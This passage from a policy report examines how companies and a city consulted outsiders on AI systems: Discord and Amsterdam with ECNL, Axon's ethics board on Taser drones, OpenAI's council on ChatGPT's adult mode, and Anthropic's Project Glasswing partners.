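Other researchers at Google have worked on problem formulation, a stage the roundtable seldom seems to have reached. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people affected by a problem work together to diagram its causes before developers specify a model. The method, community-based system dynamics, was already used in public health, ecology and social work.

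Participants write down the things that matter and connect them with arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means that a rise in one thing leads to a rise in the other, and a minus sign means that it leads to a fall. In Martin and colleagues' example, about lending, payments raise a group's average credit score. A higher score brings the group more loans and so more borrowers, whose payments raise the score again. Defaults lower the score, and then fewer people in the group get loans. A data scientist who looks only at today's scores will take them as a fact about the borrowers, but the drawing shows that lenders' past decisions helped produce them. Participants can then add quantities and delays, and use a computer to simulate what would happen if part of the system changed.

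Martin and colleagues argue for the method mainly through the example of a tool that American health care providers used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, and used past spending to estimate them. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one can get to a doctor ten times a year and the other only four times. At $300 a visit, their care costs $3,000 and $1,200, so a model that predicts spending will rate the second patient as much healthier. Black patients in the US have had less access to care, and the tool tended to leave them out.

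Someone who had struggled to get an appointment could have added "access to care" to the drawing, with an arrow to spending. Martin and colleagues think such participation would probably have prevented the error. That is plausible, although a health economist might have spotted it too. The developers needed someone who knew that spending depends on more than illness and had a reason to say so. Prabhakaran and Martin (2020) go further and want affected people to help define what fairness means for each product, from the earliest stages of development.

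### A trial with eight participants

In *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (2023), Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues tried the method on diagnostic algorithms, working with people they had met through the Data for Black Lives II conference. They held four 90-minute video calls between September 2019 and January 2020, and built the model between calls. Eight people took part in total, two to six at a time.

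The organisers had planned to study how accurately an algorithm detects a disease. During the first call, the participants changed the question to how many of the people who develop a disease get effective treatment. An accurate diagnosis is of little use to someone who cannot get treated or does not trust doctors enough to come back. The outsiders changed the problem formulation in an hour and a half, and it helped that the organisers had no product to defend.

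The participants' question led to a simulation in which increasing screening by 15 percent raised the share of Black Americans treated by only about 2 percent. More people came for tests, but the algorithm missed the illness in some of them, and the deaths that followed kept trust low. The algorithm also appeared to work better for Black patients than for white patients when it actually worked worse, because Black patients whose illness it had missed were less likely to return, so fewer of its mistakes were discovered. This made it less effective to collect more data on each group only until the algorithm seemed good enough for that group, since developers stopped too soon for Black patients.

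Kuhlberg and colleagues used real data where they could but took other values from the conversation, such as the assumption that people remember a death twice as long as a good experience, so these numbers are not forecasts. The simulation is better evidence that a plausible fairness measure can fail in a way its designers would not notice.

### From the drawing to a product

No company had to act on the participants' question, and the published account did not fully preserve it. *Using societal context knowledge to foster the responsible application of AI* (Martin, 2023) presents the resulting diagram as an explanation of why developers lack training data from marginalised groups. In that explanation, trust matters because it leads to more screening, which produces more data. This is closer to the organisers' original concern with the algorithm than to the participants' concern with treatment.

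Martin also reports that a Google unit used the team's broader approach, which organises knowledge about society for developers, on an existing product that detects toxic comments. The unit applied it while preparing data and evaluating the model, after the decision about what to build. Martin says future work will focus on problem formulation.

More recent projects have taught the method to professionals or made its results easier for developers to use. *Enhancing AI-Based Clinical Interventions through Community-Based System Dynamics* describes workshops for 25 clinicians, who know far more about hospitals than most developers do but are not the patients. *SYMBIOSIS* (2025) presents a platform that uses AI to help developers work with such models without training in the notation. The platform could spread a community's knowledge to many more projects. It could also let developers use a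 diagram without ever speaking to the people who drew it, so those people might never get the chance to object to a new use.

This method lets a company that worries about leaks learn a good deal about a problem before it reveals its plans. A patient association, for example, can explain why people miss appointments without knowing what the company intends to build. But the association cannot tell the company to drop a plan it does not know about.

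## Consultation at the idea stage: Discord and the city of Amsterdam

In 2024, the chat service Discord and the city of Amsterdam each consulted outsiders about an AI system they were still designing. Both were trying a method from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation that works on human rights. Amsterdam can name changes it made as a result. Discord seems to have consulted people at an earlier stage, but neither it nor ECNL has named a product that changed.

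### The framework

ECNL and SocietyInside, which studies public trust and governance, consulted nearly 300 people for their Framework for Meaningful Engagement (2023), a guide for organisers of consultations. The current version, *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), sets three conditions. "Shared purpose" means the consultation serves the people affected or the wider public as well as the organiser. "Trustworthy process" means it is inclusive, fair and competent, and the organiser is open about what participants cannot change. "Visible impact" means comments contribute significantly to a decision or change the product, and the organiser explains why it rejected other comments.

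ECNL and SocietyInside warn companies that outsiders may find the premise of a system harmful, which would force a large change of plan. They therefore advise finding a supporter on the board and deciding who will respond before the consultation starts. In its announcement of the new version, also titled *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), ECNL writes that engagement is meaningful only when it has concrete outcomes, from significant changes to dropping a system whose risks nobody can reduce. This definition is too strict if taken literally, because it would exclude a consultation in which outsiders examined a good plan and approved it.

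After the two pilots and a round of expert interviews, ECNL revised the framework to make it more useful to engineers and to cover large language models. Version 2.0, released in November 2025, keeps the three conditions. Its technical advice includes keeping a public log of changes and using machine learning to sort large numbers of comments by theme. Sorting could save a small team weeks of reading, but the team might also miss a single comment that rejects the whole project.

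The framework has little advice on trade secrets. One checklist item is whether organisers answer tricky questions honestly within the limits of confidentiality, but the framework has no instructions for showing outsiders a secret plan.

### Five consultations on moderation

When Discord and ECNL announced their pilot in December 2023, ECNL (2023) expected it to cover the use of language models in child safety, including flagging content, educating users and moderation. The programme for the first session, MozFest's *ECNL X DISCORD* (2024), gives the same description. But ECNL's *From theory to practice* (2025), published after the pilot, describes the subject as models for dealing with abuse and harassment, with a focus on teenagers. Neither partner explains the change, so it is unclear whether participants contributed to it.

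ECNL lists five rounds of consultation.

| Date | Place | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | MozFest, Amsterdam | Technical experts in digital rights |
| September 2024 | Global Gathering, Lisbon | Advocates from the "Global Majority", roughly Africa, Asia and Latin America |
| October 2024 | Discord's headquarters, San Francisco | Experts in AI and content moderation |
| January–February 2025 | Online | Young people |
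| February 2025 | RightsCon, Taipei | Content moderation experts from the Asia-Pacific region |

Discord counts six events in its own account, *Designing safer player spaces with AI*, perhaps because the young people met more than once. It also mentions casual players and teenagers from partner organisations. The pilot therefore consulted civil society, technical experts and ordinary users. The partners do not say how many people attended each session. They report most of the lessons without saying which group they came from, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rights groups and the players disagreed.

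Discord paid for travel, venues and catering, and compensated online participants, but two American philanthropic organisations, the Mott Foundation and the Omidyar Network, funded ECNL's work. ECNL could therefore criticise Discord without losing income, unlike the members of Google's roundtable. It still needed Discord's help to reach the right staff and hold the sessions, and ECNL acknowledges that this created an imbalance.

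Staff from trust and safety, product policy, law and engineering took part. According to ECNL and SocietyInside, the chief legal officer and the senior director of policy also supported the pilot. This mix of staff and senior support is unusual. In Kallina and colleagues' interviews, the people who met outsiders often could not get colleagues to act on what they heard. At Discord, engineers could hear a comment themselves, and at least two senior people had a reason to care what happened to it.

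### What counts as harassment

Discord says it learned that players talk fast and use many in-jokes, and that what sounds aggressive to an outsider may be how a team bonds. A model that doesn't allow for this can also miss subtle harassment. Teenagers and young adults explained that slang changes from week to week and that sarcasm can reverse the meaning of a message. Discord also mentions that a model may make mistakes in languages that are rare in its training data.

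Some of these comments concern the problem formulation. Suppose a player writes "you're trash" to a friend after a lost match, and a stranger writes the same words to someone he has followed from one group to another. A model that predicts whether a message contains an insult will give the same result for both. The team could instead try to predict whether the message is unwelcome, but the model would then need data about how the two people usually talk to each other. Players might welcome the better predictions, while a privacy group might object to the extra data.

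It is less clear whether participants could question building an AI product at all. ECNL wanted to hear what kind of product would help rather than harm, which leaves room for the answer "none", but Discord describes the challenge as how to build with AI responsibly, which assumes that it will build something. Neither partner reports whether any participant said that software should not judge teenagers' conversations at all.

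ECNL found that consulting so early left less concrete information to share and less direction for the discussion. This is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, but it should be milder here than for a completely new technology, because people who have used chat services already know what it is like to be harassed or to get a warning for a joke.

### What Discord did next

ECNL says that starting early allowed its input to influence "multiple product areas", but it does not name them or say how much of that input came from participants. It also writes that it could only make recommendations and depended on Discord to carry them out. ECNL and SocietyInside report that Discord promised at the end of the pilot to use the feedback in its products and to report on the changes. In its own account, Discord says only that it is reviewing the findings.

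The most concrete change came in 2024, when Discord set up a group within its policy team to bring the views of users and experts into AI development early. Discord does not say whether the pilot led to this, but the group's aim matches the pilot's. A permanent group could matter more than a change to any one model.

Discord's transparency report for March 2025 to March 2026 does not mention the pilot or explain how the harassment models work (Discord, 2026). Discord received 11.1 million reports of harassment and bullying in that period, almost a third of all reports other than spam. It permanently disabled 16,288 accounts for harassment and bullying and took milder action on 236,519. Users made 199,482 appeals, and Discord granted about 6 percent of them. Discord also made more use of warnings and temporary restrictions for harassment, so a mistaken flag should now do less damage. Most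 of the report's figures are not comparable with earlier years, so they cannot show whether mistakes became rarer.

No independent evaluation of the pilot seems to exist, and ECNL never meant the pilot as an audit. Outside reporting concerns Discord's other systems. Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, reports that Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 users after software that matches images against known harmful material flagged pictures such as chessboards. Discord blamed a bug. The bans are not evidence about the harassment models, which have a different task.

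Discord planned to check users' ages by estimating them from their accounts and activity. Anyone it could not identify as an adult would have to scan their face or upload an identity document to avoid the restrictions on teenagers' accounts. In *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objected to the idea itself, arguing that Discord should not impose such checks where no law requires them. It also noted that attackers had obtained identity documents, selfies and other sensitive information belonging to about 70,000 users the year before.

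That same month, Discord postponed the worldwide launch from March to the second half of 2026 and announced stricter rules for the companies that estimate age from faces. Discord attributed the delay to feedback from users, so EFF may have had little influence on the decision. According to an editor's note on Discord's *Getting Global Age Assurance Right*, the company has since launched a version in which most users do not need to confirm their age group.

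The public row therefore led to publicly known changes, while the partners have not named any that came from several months of early consultation. But Discord still aimed to sort users by age. As one would expect with a mature system, the row mainly affected the rollout date, the safeguards and how many people would have to prove their age.

Discord may have consulted civil society privately about the age checks, but the partners' accounts of the pilot do not mention the checks. If it did not, the selection problem can arise even inside a willing company. The project Discord opened to outsiders was meant to protect teenagers from bullies, which few people oppose. Age checks are more contentious, because many people object to handing over a passport to talk to their friends.

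### The scan bike in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's scan bike carries cameras and software that recognises objects in the street, such as building containers, scaffolding and portable toilets. The city wants to use it to manage public space. The cameras can also photograph people walking past.

The City of Amsterdam (2024) began by surveying 862 members of its research panel in August 2023. Nearly 90 percent knew about the cars that the city already used to scan for parking violations, and about two thirds viewed them favourably. A majority thought it important to make people and number plates unrecognisable in the images. The city also used the survey to recruit residents for meetings. ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025) describes a focus group of about 40 people, followed by a panel of 15 that deliberately included both supporters and critics of AI.

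At the first meeting in February 2024, ten residents and representatives of five research and educational institutions discussed privacy and whether other agencies might misuse the images. In design sessions from April to June, they considered four options for the data, from storing many images to keeping only the location of each object. They also suggested ways to make the bike recognisable. In July, researchers from the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences watched how people reacted to the bike in the street and found that many did not fully understand what it was for.

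The city then changed how long it keeps data and when, where and how often the bike scans, and added lights and recognisable stickers. The team recorded residents' concerns in their own words, linked them to design decisions and explained when it could not follow a suggestion. This is much better evidence of influence than Discord has offered, although it also comes from the partners.

According to ECNL, residents in the focus group also asked whether the vehicle should exist at all and explored less intrusive alternatives. The project team let them discuss this instead of ruling it out of scope. The city's published summary mentions their worries about privacy and misuse but not this more basic question. The project continued, with a sticker that tells passers-by there is a camera on the bike but does not give them a way to refuse.

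The city may still have been right to continue. Most people in its survey liked the scan cars, and ECNL reports that residents and staff saw the final system as more legitimate because it reflected their comments. But the consultation probably came too late to test the premise fairly. The city invited residents to take part in the "implementation" of a scan bike, so it had already chosen the tool. At the idea stage, it could have asked how to keep track of building containers, and someone might have suggested making builders report them.

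The team also kept developing the technology while residents deliberated. It had good reason to, because the consultation added months to the normal schedule and some people felt it was holding up the project. But each month of development made it harder to accept the argument that there should be no bike.

### A city's duties and a company's

A speaker in IGF's *Better products and policies through stakeholder engagement* (2024) explained that, under the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, states have obligations, while companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. Under the principles, companies should also consult the people they affect. BSR's *Effective Engagement with Technology Companies* (2024) adds that laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act increasingly require consultation.

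Dutch municipalities have a firmer duty to consult in some areas. The Dutch Cycling Embassy notes that they must involve residents in spatial plans, though the law does not prescribe a method. This duty may not have applied in Amsterdam, since a camera on a bicycle is probably not a spatial plan. A duty to consult also does not remove the fear of unwelcome answers. In a separate cycling project, municipalities hesitated to take part because they worried about raising expectations.

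The practical differences matter more in these two cases. Someone who dislikes Discord's moderation can leave, though they would lose touch with friends, while a resident can hardly avoid a bike that might come down any street. But residents can vote against the people who run the city. Amsterdam also tied the consultation to its ordinary procedures. It set aside €30,000 for participation and required AI suppliers, in its public tender, to help gather residents' input. It added a document to the decision-making process to inform the city's board of residents' concerns and the team's response.

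A company could copy all three measures. Adding a page of objections to the papers for the meeting that approves a product would take almost no work, and the page would reach the people who can still reject the product. Amsterdam also lists its object-recognition software in a public register of algorithms. A company would find that harder to do, because its competitors would read the register too.

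Neither pilot tested whether outsiders can comment on a secret project. The city had no competitors to keep the bike secret from. Discord announced its pilot in advance and held three of the five consultations at gatherings for digital rights advocates and experts, where a company would be unlikely to reveal an unannounced product. The partners mention no confidentiality agreement in their accounts, so the pilots offer little guidance on the terms of a confidential channel.

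### Willing partners

ECNL says it would enthusiastically work with more organisations that share its aims, but cannot partner with many AI developers because it believes they could not or would not involve outsiders meaningfully. This is sensible for a small organisation, because lending its name to a sham consultation would help the company with participation washing and waste participants' time.

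But this means the pilots show what willing partners can do. Suppose four of 20 hypothetical developers are willing, and early consultation would change a product's purpose at two of those four and at only one of the other 16. Pilots with the willing developers would suggest a success rate of 50 percent, when the rate for all 20 is 15 percent. The gap will be large whenever ECNL is good at telling which companies are serious.

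Two pilots without a comparison cannot confirm that involving people early makes a system more likely to reflect their values, although ECNL writes in *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle* that both did. Amsterdam might have added the stickers even if it had consulted people only a month before launch, and Discord, whose chief legal officer supports outside feedback, might have improved its models anyway.

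The pilots are stronger evidence against the claim that early consultation is impossible, since one example is enough to refute it. Discord's engineers discussed models with rights advocates while the company was still deciding what to build, with no obvious harm to the company. ECNL may run further pilots on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It would learn more from a partner it had doubts about, though it would have to warn participants that their work might have no effect.

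## When advisers object before launch: Axon's Taser drone and ChatGPT's adult mode

Axon and OpenAI, unlike Discord and Amsterdam, had to decide what to do when their advisers formally opposed a whole project. Axon makes police body cameras and the Taser, a weapon that fires barbed probes and uses electricity to make a person's muscles contract. In 2022, most of its AI ethics board advised it not to try out drones that carry Tasers. In January 2026, OpenAI's advisers on well-being objected to erotic conversations in ChatGPT. Both groups could only advise, and both companies continued despite the objections, then stopped within months, at least for a time.

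### The terms of Axon's ethics board

Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018. The board had eleven members from fields such as computer science, policing and civil liberties, according to its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon offered each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings.

The members signed non-disclosure agreements. They could speak freely about a product once Axon had made it public, but had to keep quiet about any product Axon never brought to production. In return, Axon promised to let the board discuss risky technology while the company was still considering it. The board had no veto, like Google's roundtable, and Axon did not promise to follow its advice or even answer it.

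Axon had also asked people from civil rights groups to join the board. Most declined, some partly because of the non-disclosure agreements. In April 2018, about 40 groups argued in an open letter to the board that certain products, above all live face recognition on body cameras, are unethical whatever the safeguards, and that the board should put people from heavily policed communities at the centre of its work. EFF signed the letter. Its surveillance litigation director later sat on the board, but EFF (2022) pointed out that she did so in a personal capacity rather than as EFF's representative.

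### Advice that cost Axon little

The board wanted to hear about products before Axon began to design them. The board nearly got this with face recognition. Axon told the board that it was researching the subject but had no staff working on a product that matches faces against a database.

Members and Axon employees imagined three fairly mild uses: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list. Even these were complicated. Asking the driver for consent, for example, is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people often don't feel free to refuse a police officer.

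In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was too unreliable for body cameras, and less accurate for women, young people and people of colour. It asked Axon not to develop face-matching products. Axon agreed the same day, according to the Policing Project (2019), a centre at New York University's law school that provided the board's staff.

Axon gave up very little by agreeing, because it had no such product to cancel. Biometric Update had also reported ten months earlier that the chief executive, Rick Smith, already thought the technology too inaccurate. The board may have turned his doubts into a public commitment, which has some value, but it probably did not change his mind. A better example of the board's influence is a new software tool for collecting data from social media sites, which Axon withdrew after the board objected, according to the Policing Project's *Statement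 of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

Smith's commitment was also temporary. Complex reported that he said Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time". In December 2025, Axon and the police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began testing cameras that check faces against watch lists of about 7,000 people. Sentinel Colorado reported that around 50 officers would wear them without seeing the matches, which staff would analyse later. Smith said the technology had become much more accurate and described the trial as early research. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board, wanted Axon to publish evidence of the improvement.

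The board had objected mainly to errors and bias, and had left open whether accurate face recognition could ever be acceptable. A company can meet that kind of objection by waiting for better technology. The civil rights groups had also warned about errors, but they thought live face recognition would discourage people from attending protests, which greater accuracy would not prevent.

### A year on one use of a drone

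Axon had been discussing a Taser drone since at least 2019 and told the board about it in 2021. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes more than a year of work on the proposal. Some members ruled out certain uses at once, such as controlling protests or patrolling the border. The board then concentrated on the use it found most persuasive, which was stopping someone with a weapon without shooting them. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so police in that situation often use a gun instead. If they could fire a Taser from a drone, they might not have to kill the person.

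Members wanted to debate this in concrete terms, so they designed a limited trial with every safeguard they thought it needed. A person would make each decision to fire, and a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon first. The local legislature would have to approve the drones. Police would publish video of each incident, and Axon could disable the drones of any department that misused them.

They also asked whether Tasers reduce violence, and Axon paid a social scientist to review the research. In a study of Chicago, police used force 10 percent more often overall after getting Tasers and did not use their guns any less. In a British study, officers used force 23 percent more often on shifts with Tasers, though more aggressive officers may have volunteered for the weapon first. A third study, from Las Vegas, was more favourable but relied on a training exercise in which nobody was in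 danger.

In May 2022, the board voted eight to four against the trial. The four in favour pointed out that American police had shot and killed more than a thousand people in the past year. They thought the safeguards were good enough to justify a trial in a few cities.

The majority doubted that American police would keep to the rules, even assuming that Axon adopted all the safeguards. It did not ask for better safeguards or dispute the goal of fewer police shootings. Departments often fail to enforce their own policies, and officers almost never pay damages themselves. A fired officer can often find work at another of the country's about 18,000 departments. One study found that in an average year, just under 1,100 previously fired officers were working for the police in Florida.

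The objection is that police should not have such a weapon under present conditions. Axon could not have met it by changing the drone, because the remedies lay with legislatures, courts and the police. The minority could reply that a trial would at least produce evidence, but the trial assumed an ideal police department. Good results from a few such departments would reveal little about the thousands of others that might buy the drone later.

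### The school announcement

Less than three weeks after the vote, before the board had explained its reasons to the company, Smith announced a much larger plan. A gunman had just killed 21 people at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, and on 2 June Axon said it had formally begun to develop a Taser drone that could disable such an attacker in less than 60 seconds. The plan would also give the police live access to networks of security cameras.

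The board had discussed schools only briefly and had never evaluated the idea. Members learned of the announcement a few days in advance and begged Smith to hold off. They doubted the drones would work, because mass shooters often wear body armour and drones cannot fly through closed doors. They also expected schools to use the cameras to punish pupils for minor offences. All of them signed a statement of dissent, which Axon posted on Twitter shortly after its announcement.

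Smith gave his reasons in interviews that appear in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. He was appalled that the police in Uvalde had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman, and he feared that the public would lose interest in new ideas within six months. He also said that no product existed and that he would keep consulting the board. These are reasons to join a public debate quickly, but they do not explain why he had to announce formal development when Friedman estimated that Axon could not have anything ready for a couple of years.

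On 6 June, nine of the twelve members resigned. Only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine had supported it. That member is very unlikely to have left because Axon rejected the board's advice. In their statement, the nine wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They could not accept that Smith had rushed ahead without the consultation Axon had promised, and with a degree of surveillance they had warned against for years.

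Axon paused the project the same day. Police Magazine reported that Smith now called the school drone "an idea, not a product". The resignations may have forced the pause, but many people had also complained on social media, and the two effects are hard to separate.

The pause did not last. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that by April 2023 Axon was again describing weapons on robots as a long-term opportunity. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. A foundation that held shares asked shareholders to vote to end the work. Axon replied that police could have used an armed drone instead of lethal force in 57 percent of fatal shootings, but it did not share the analysis behind that figure. In September 2023, Axon said it was still exploring the idea and had nothing for sale.

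In October 2026, *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reported that a Florida high school had installed drones from a company other than Axon, equipped with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel. The board had worried that if Axon sold an armed drone, competitors would follow with fewer safeguards. This competitor did not wait for Axon, and Axon's former advisers have no say over its safeguards.

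### OpenAI's council and the erotic mode

OpenAI introduced its council on 14 October 2025. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) presents the members as individual researchers and experts in subjects such as psychology, child development and human-computer interaction. One works for a nonprofit that studies the effects of AI on children, and another used to run a health foundation, but nobody elected them to represent civil society, and no organisation sent them or has to answer for what they say. OpenAI wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make", so the council has no veto.

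Hours later, the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. OpenAI had met the council in person the week before. Altman's post surprised his own employees, so the staff at that meeting may not have known there was anything to raise.

The Wall Street Journal reported the council's reaction, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises that report. When OpenAI briefed the council on the planned "adult mode" in January 2026, the members objected unanimously. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to access the mode. Some people had killed themselves after forming intense attachments to ChatGPT, and one member warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told them it intended to go ahead.

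The two arguments call for different responses. Better age checks would address at least part of the worry about minors, so that is mostly an objection to the safeguards. The worry about dependence is an objection to the idea behind the product, because age checks would not help a lonely adult who uses it exactly as OpenAI intends and comes to depend on it.

OpenAI's system for estimating whether a user is an adult at one point mistook minors for adults about 12 percent of the time. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate, if it applied to all of them, could have given about 12 million minors access to adult mode. The rate may have improved since. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* includes OpenAI's reply that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

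Altman argued that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults" and was not the world's "elected moral police". According to the Journal, he had also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. That commercial motive does not make his argument about treating users like adults wrong. Psychologists can estimate better than Altman how many people will become dependent on a chatbot, but they have no special authority on whether adults should be free to take that risk. But OpenAI had asked them about well-being, and they answered clearly.

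### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had planned to launch adult mode in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch without setting a new date. It said that it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part. Employees had warned about compulsive use and about chats replacing real relationships. Engineers were also struggling to allow erotica while blocking scenes of abuse.

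Later that month OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from staff, investors and advisers. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). But it also said it was concentrating on other products, TechSpot reported, and that week it had closed its video app, Sora, for the same reason.

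The council probably had some influence, since OpenAI wanted to study emotional attachment, which was the council's main worry. But OpenAI heard that worry in January and carried on. By March, investors and staff were saying similar things, the press had the story, and the company was cutting products anyway. Any of these could have led to the same decision without the council.

The feature had not returned by September 2026. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that it had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

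### How far each project had got

| | Face recognition | Taser drone | Adult mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage when advisers objected | Research only | Drawings and an internal firing test | Publicly announced, launch due within months |
| Main objection | Errors and bias | Premise, given the state of policing | Premise for adults, safeguards for minors |
| Who could stop it | Axon's chief executive | Axon's chief executive | OpenAI's leadership |
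| First response | Axon agreed | Axon announced a wider plan | OpenAI continued |

Axon had only made some computer drawings and checked that a flying drone could fire Taser darts, so it had little more to lose by dropping the drone than by dropping face recognition. But Smith had described a Taser drone stopping a shooting at a daycare centre in his 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, and he seems to have believed in the idea sincerely. Early feedback takes little work to act on, but that doesn't help much when the person who decides has been attached to the idea for years.

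Adult mode was further along. Altman had already promised the feature in a public post by the time OpenAI briefed the council, so the company could not drop it without publicly backing down. If OpenAI had briefed the council before the post, the only downside would have been a delay in posting.

### Resignation and publicity

When a company ignores its advisers, they can repeat their objections, resign or go public. If they had a veto, they would not need to resign or go public. A review channel could instead require companies to reply to advisers. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, would then at least have had to respond to the ethics board's objections before he announced the Taser drone.

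Advisers can carry out a threat to resign only once. The nine who left Axon's board wrote that it had given them an "unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were thinking of making. They lost that view when they resigned, and the board disbanded soon afterwards. If Axon had quietly resumed the drone project the next month, none of them would have been there to object.

Publicity has a different weakness as a sanction because it can depend on the company's cooperation. The former members could publish their report on the drone without breaking their non-disclosure agreements because Axon had already made the relevant facts public. If Axon had developed the drone in secret, they could have resigned but would have needed its permission to say why. Axon might well have given that permission, since it had agreed to a public report on the board's decision. OpenAI's council did not publish its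 objection, and the public learned of it from a newspaper.

Both sanctions can leave a company worse off than if it had never asked for advice. News that OpenAI's own advisers opposed a product does more damage than a complaint from a group it never consulted. A manager who has been through that may show advisers fewer controversial plans next time, or ask them only about safeguards, which would make the selection problem worse.

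But companies also gain something from advisers who can embarrass them. Smith told reporters that the dissent over the drone proved "our board is not a whitewash", and he had a point, because approval means little from people who could never object. A company that wants to benefit from its advisers' reputations has to accept some public disagreement. How much it will accept probably depends on its customers, and Axon sells mainly to police departments, which may not care much what an ethics board thinks.

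### What the companies did next

In September 2022, Axon replaced its board with a weaker one, an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council under one of its own executive vice presidents. The Markup found a year later that the council's operating principles were not on Axon's website and that the old board's reports seemed to have disappeared from it. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* describes the council as independent and says that it reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year.

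Axon seems to have learned to consult less, but the resignations cannot have caused it to break its promise to consult the board, because it broke that promise before anyone resigned. The new council is also not worse in every way. Its members include community leaders and advocates of restorative justice, who may be closer to the people the civil rights groups wanted Axon to hear in 2018, and it has published a report on its work in 2023. The old board couldn't review every product either, because its members lacked the time.

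The public has lost more than the advisers have. In 2019, anyone could read why the board opposed face recognition on body cameras. When Axon (2025) announced the Edmonton trial, it wrote that it was proceeding "with insights from" the new council, which could mean the council supported the trial, opposed it or suggested a few changes.

OpenAI has continued to consult outside groups. In February 2026, a month after the council's objection, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described work with council members on a feature that lets adults name someone for ChatGPT to notify if they may need support. That was before the Journal's report, so it shows only that OpenAI could tolerate a private objection. Its actions after the publicity are a better test. In November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle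 CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI worked with child protection organisations, including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, to write warnings for users who seek sexual images of children.

Those organisations are part of civil society in a way the council is not, but they were helping with a safeguard that hardly anyone would oppose. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since shown them or the council a plan as contentious as adult mode.

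## Who gets early access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave software makers and technical testers access to models that were not for sale, or let them read internal records at the company's office. The terms are now partly public. These outsiders got much closer to the companies' work than the advisers whom Axon and OpenAI asked for an opinion about a product.

### Project Glasswing

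On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it generally. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including one that was 27 years old. Anthropic expected similar models to spread before long, so it let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to repair their software first.

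Anthropic named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It was also discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

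About 150 more organisations joined in June, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. AFP reported that Anthropic declined to name the new members, though the European Commission confirmed that the company had invited the EU's cybersecurity agency. In October, Anthropic moved the existing members into a larger programme to which security professionals can apply.

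Many of the first partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. News of the model did leak early, but through a mistake in Anthropic's own content management system. A company can evidently share a very sensitive unreleased product with many outsiders at once, at least when the outsiders are businesses with contracts and reputations to protect.

### The complaint that watchdogs were missing

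Scorah and Petras (2026) give that account of the leak in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*. They call Anthropic's decision to warn others "laudable, and warranted", but object that the company brought in no unions or organisations that work to hold AI companies to account. They argue that abilities like the model's can also threaten elections and jobs, and that most of the companies Anthropic turned to stand to profit from AI.

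Scorah and Petras co-founded Back Channel, an alliance for AI accountability, so they have an interest in seeing such groups admitted. Their complaint is right about the partners Anthropic named. The Linux Foundation is a nonprofit, but it works on software. Anthropic did not name the other 40 or so organisations at the launch, and its description of them makes it unlikely that they include a union.

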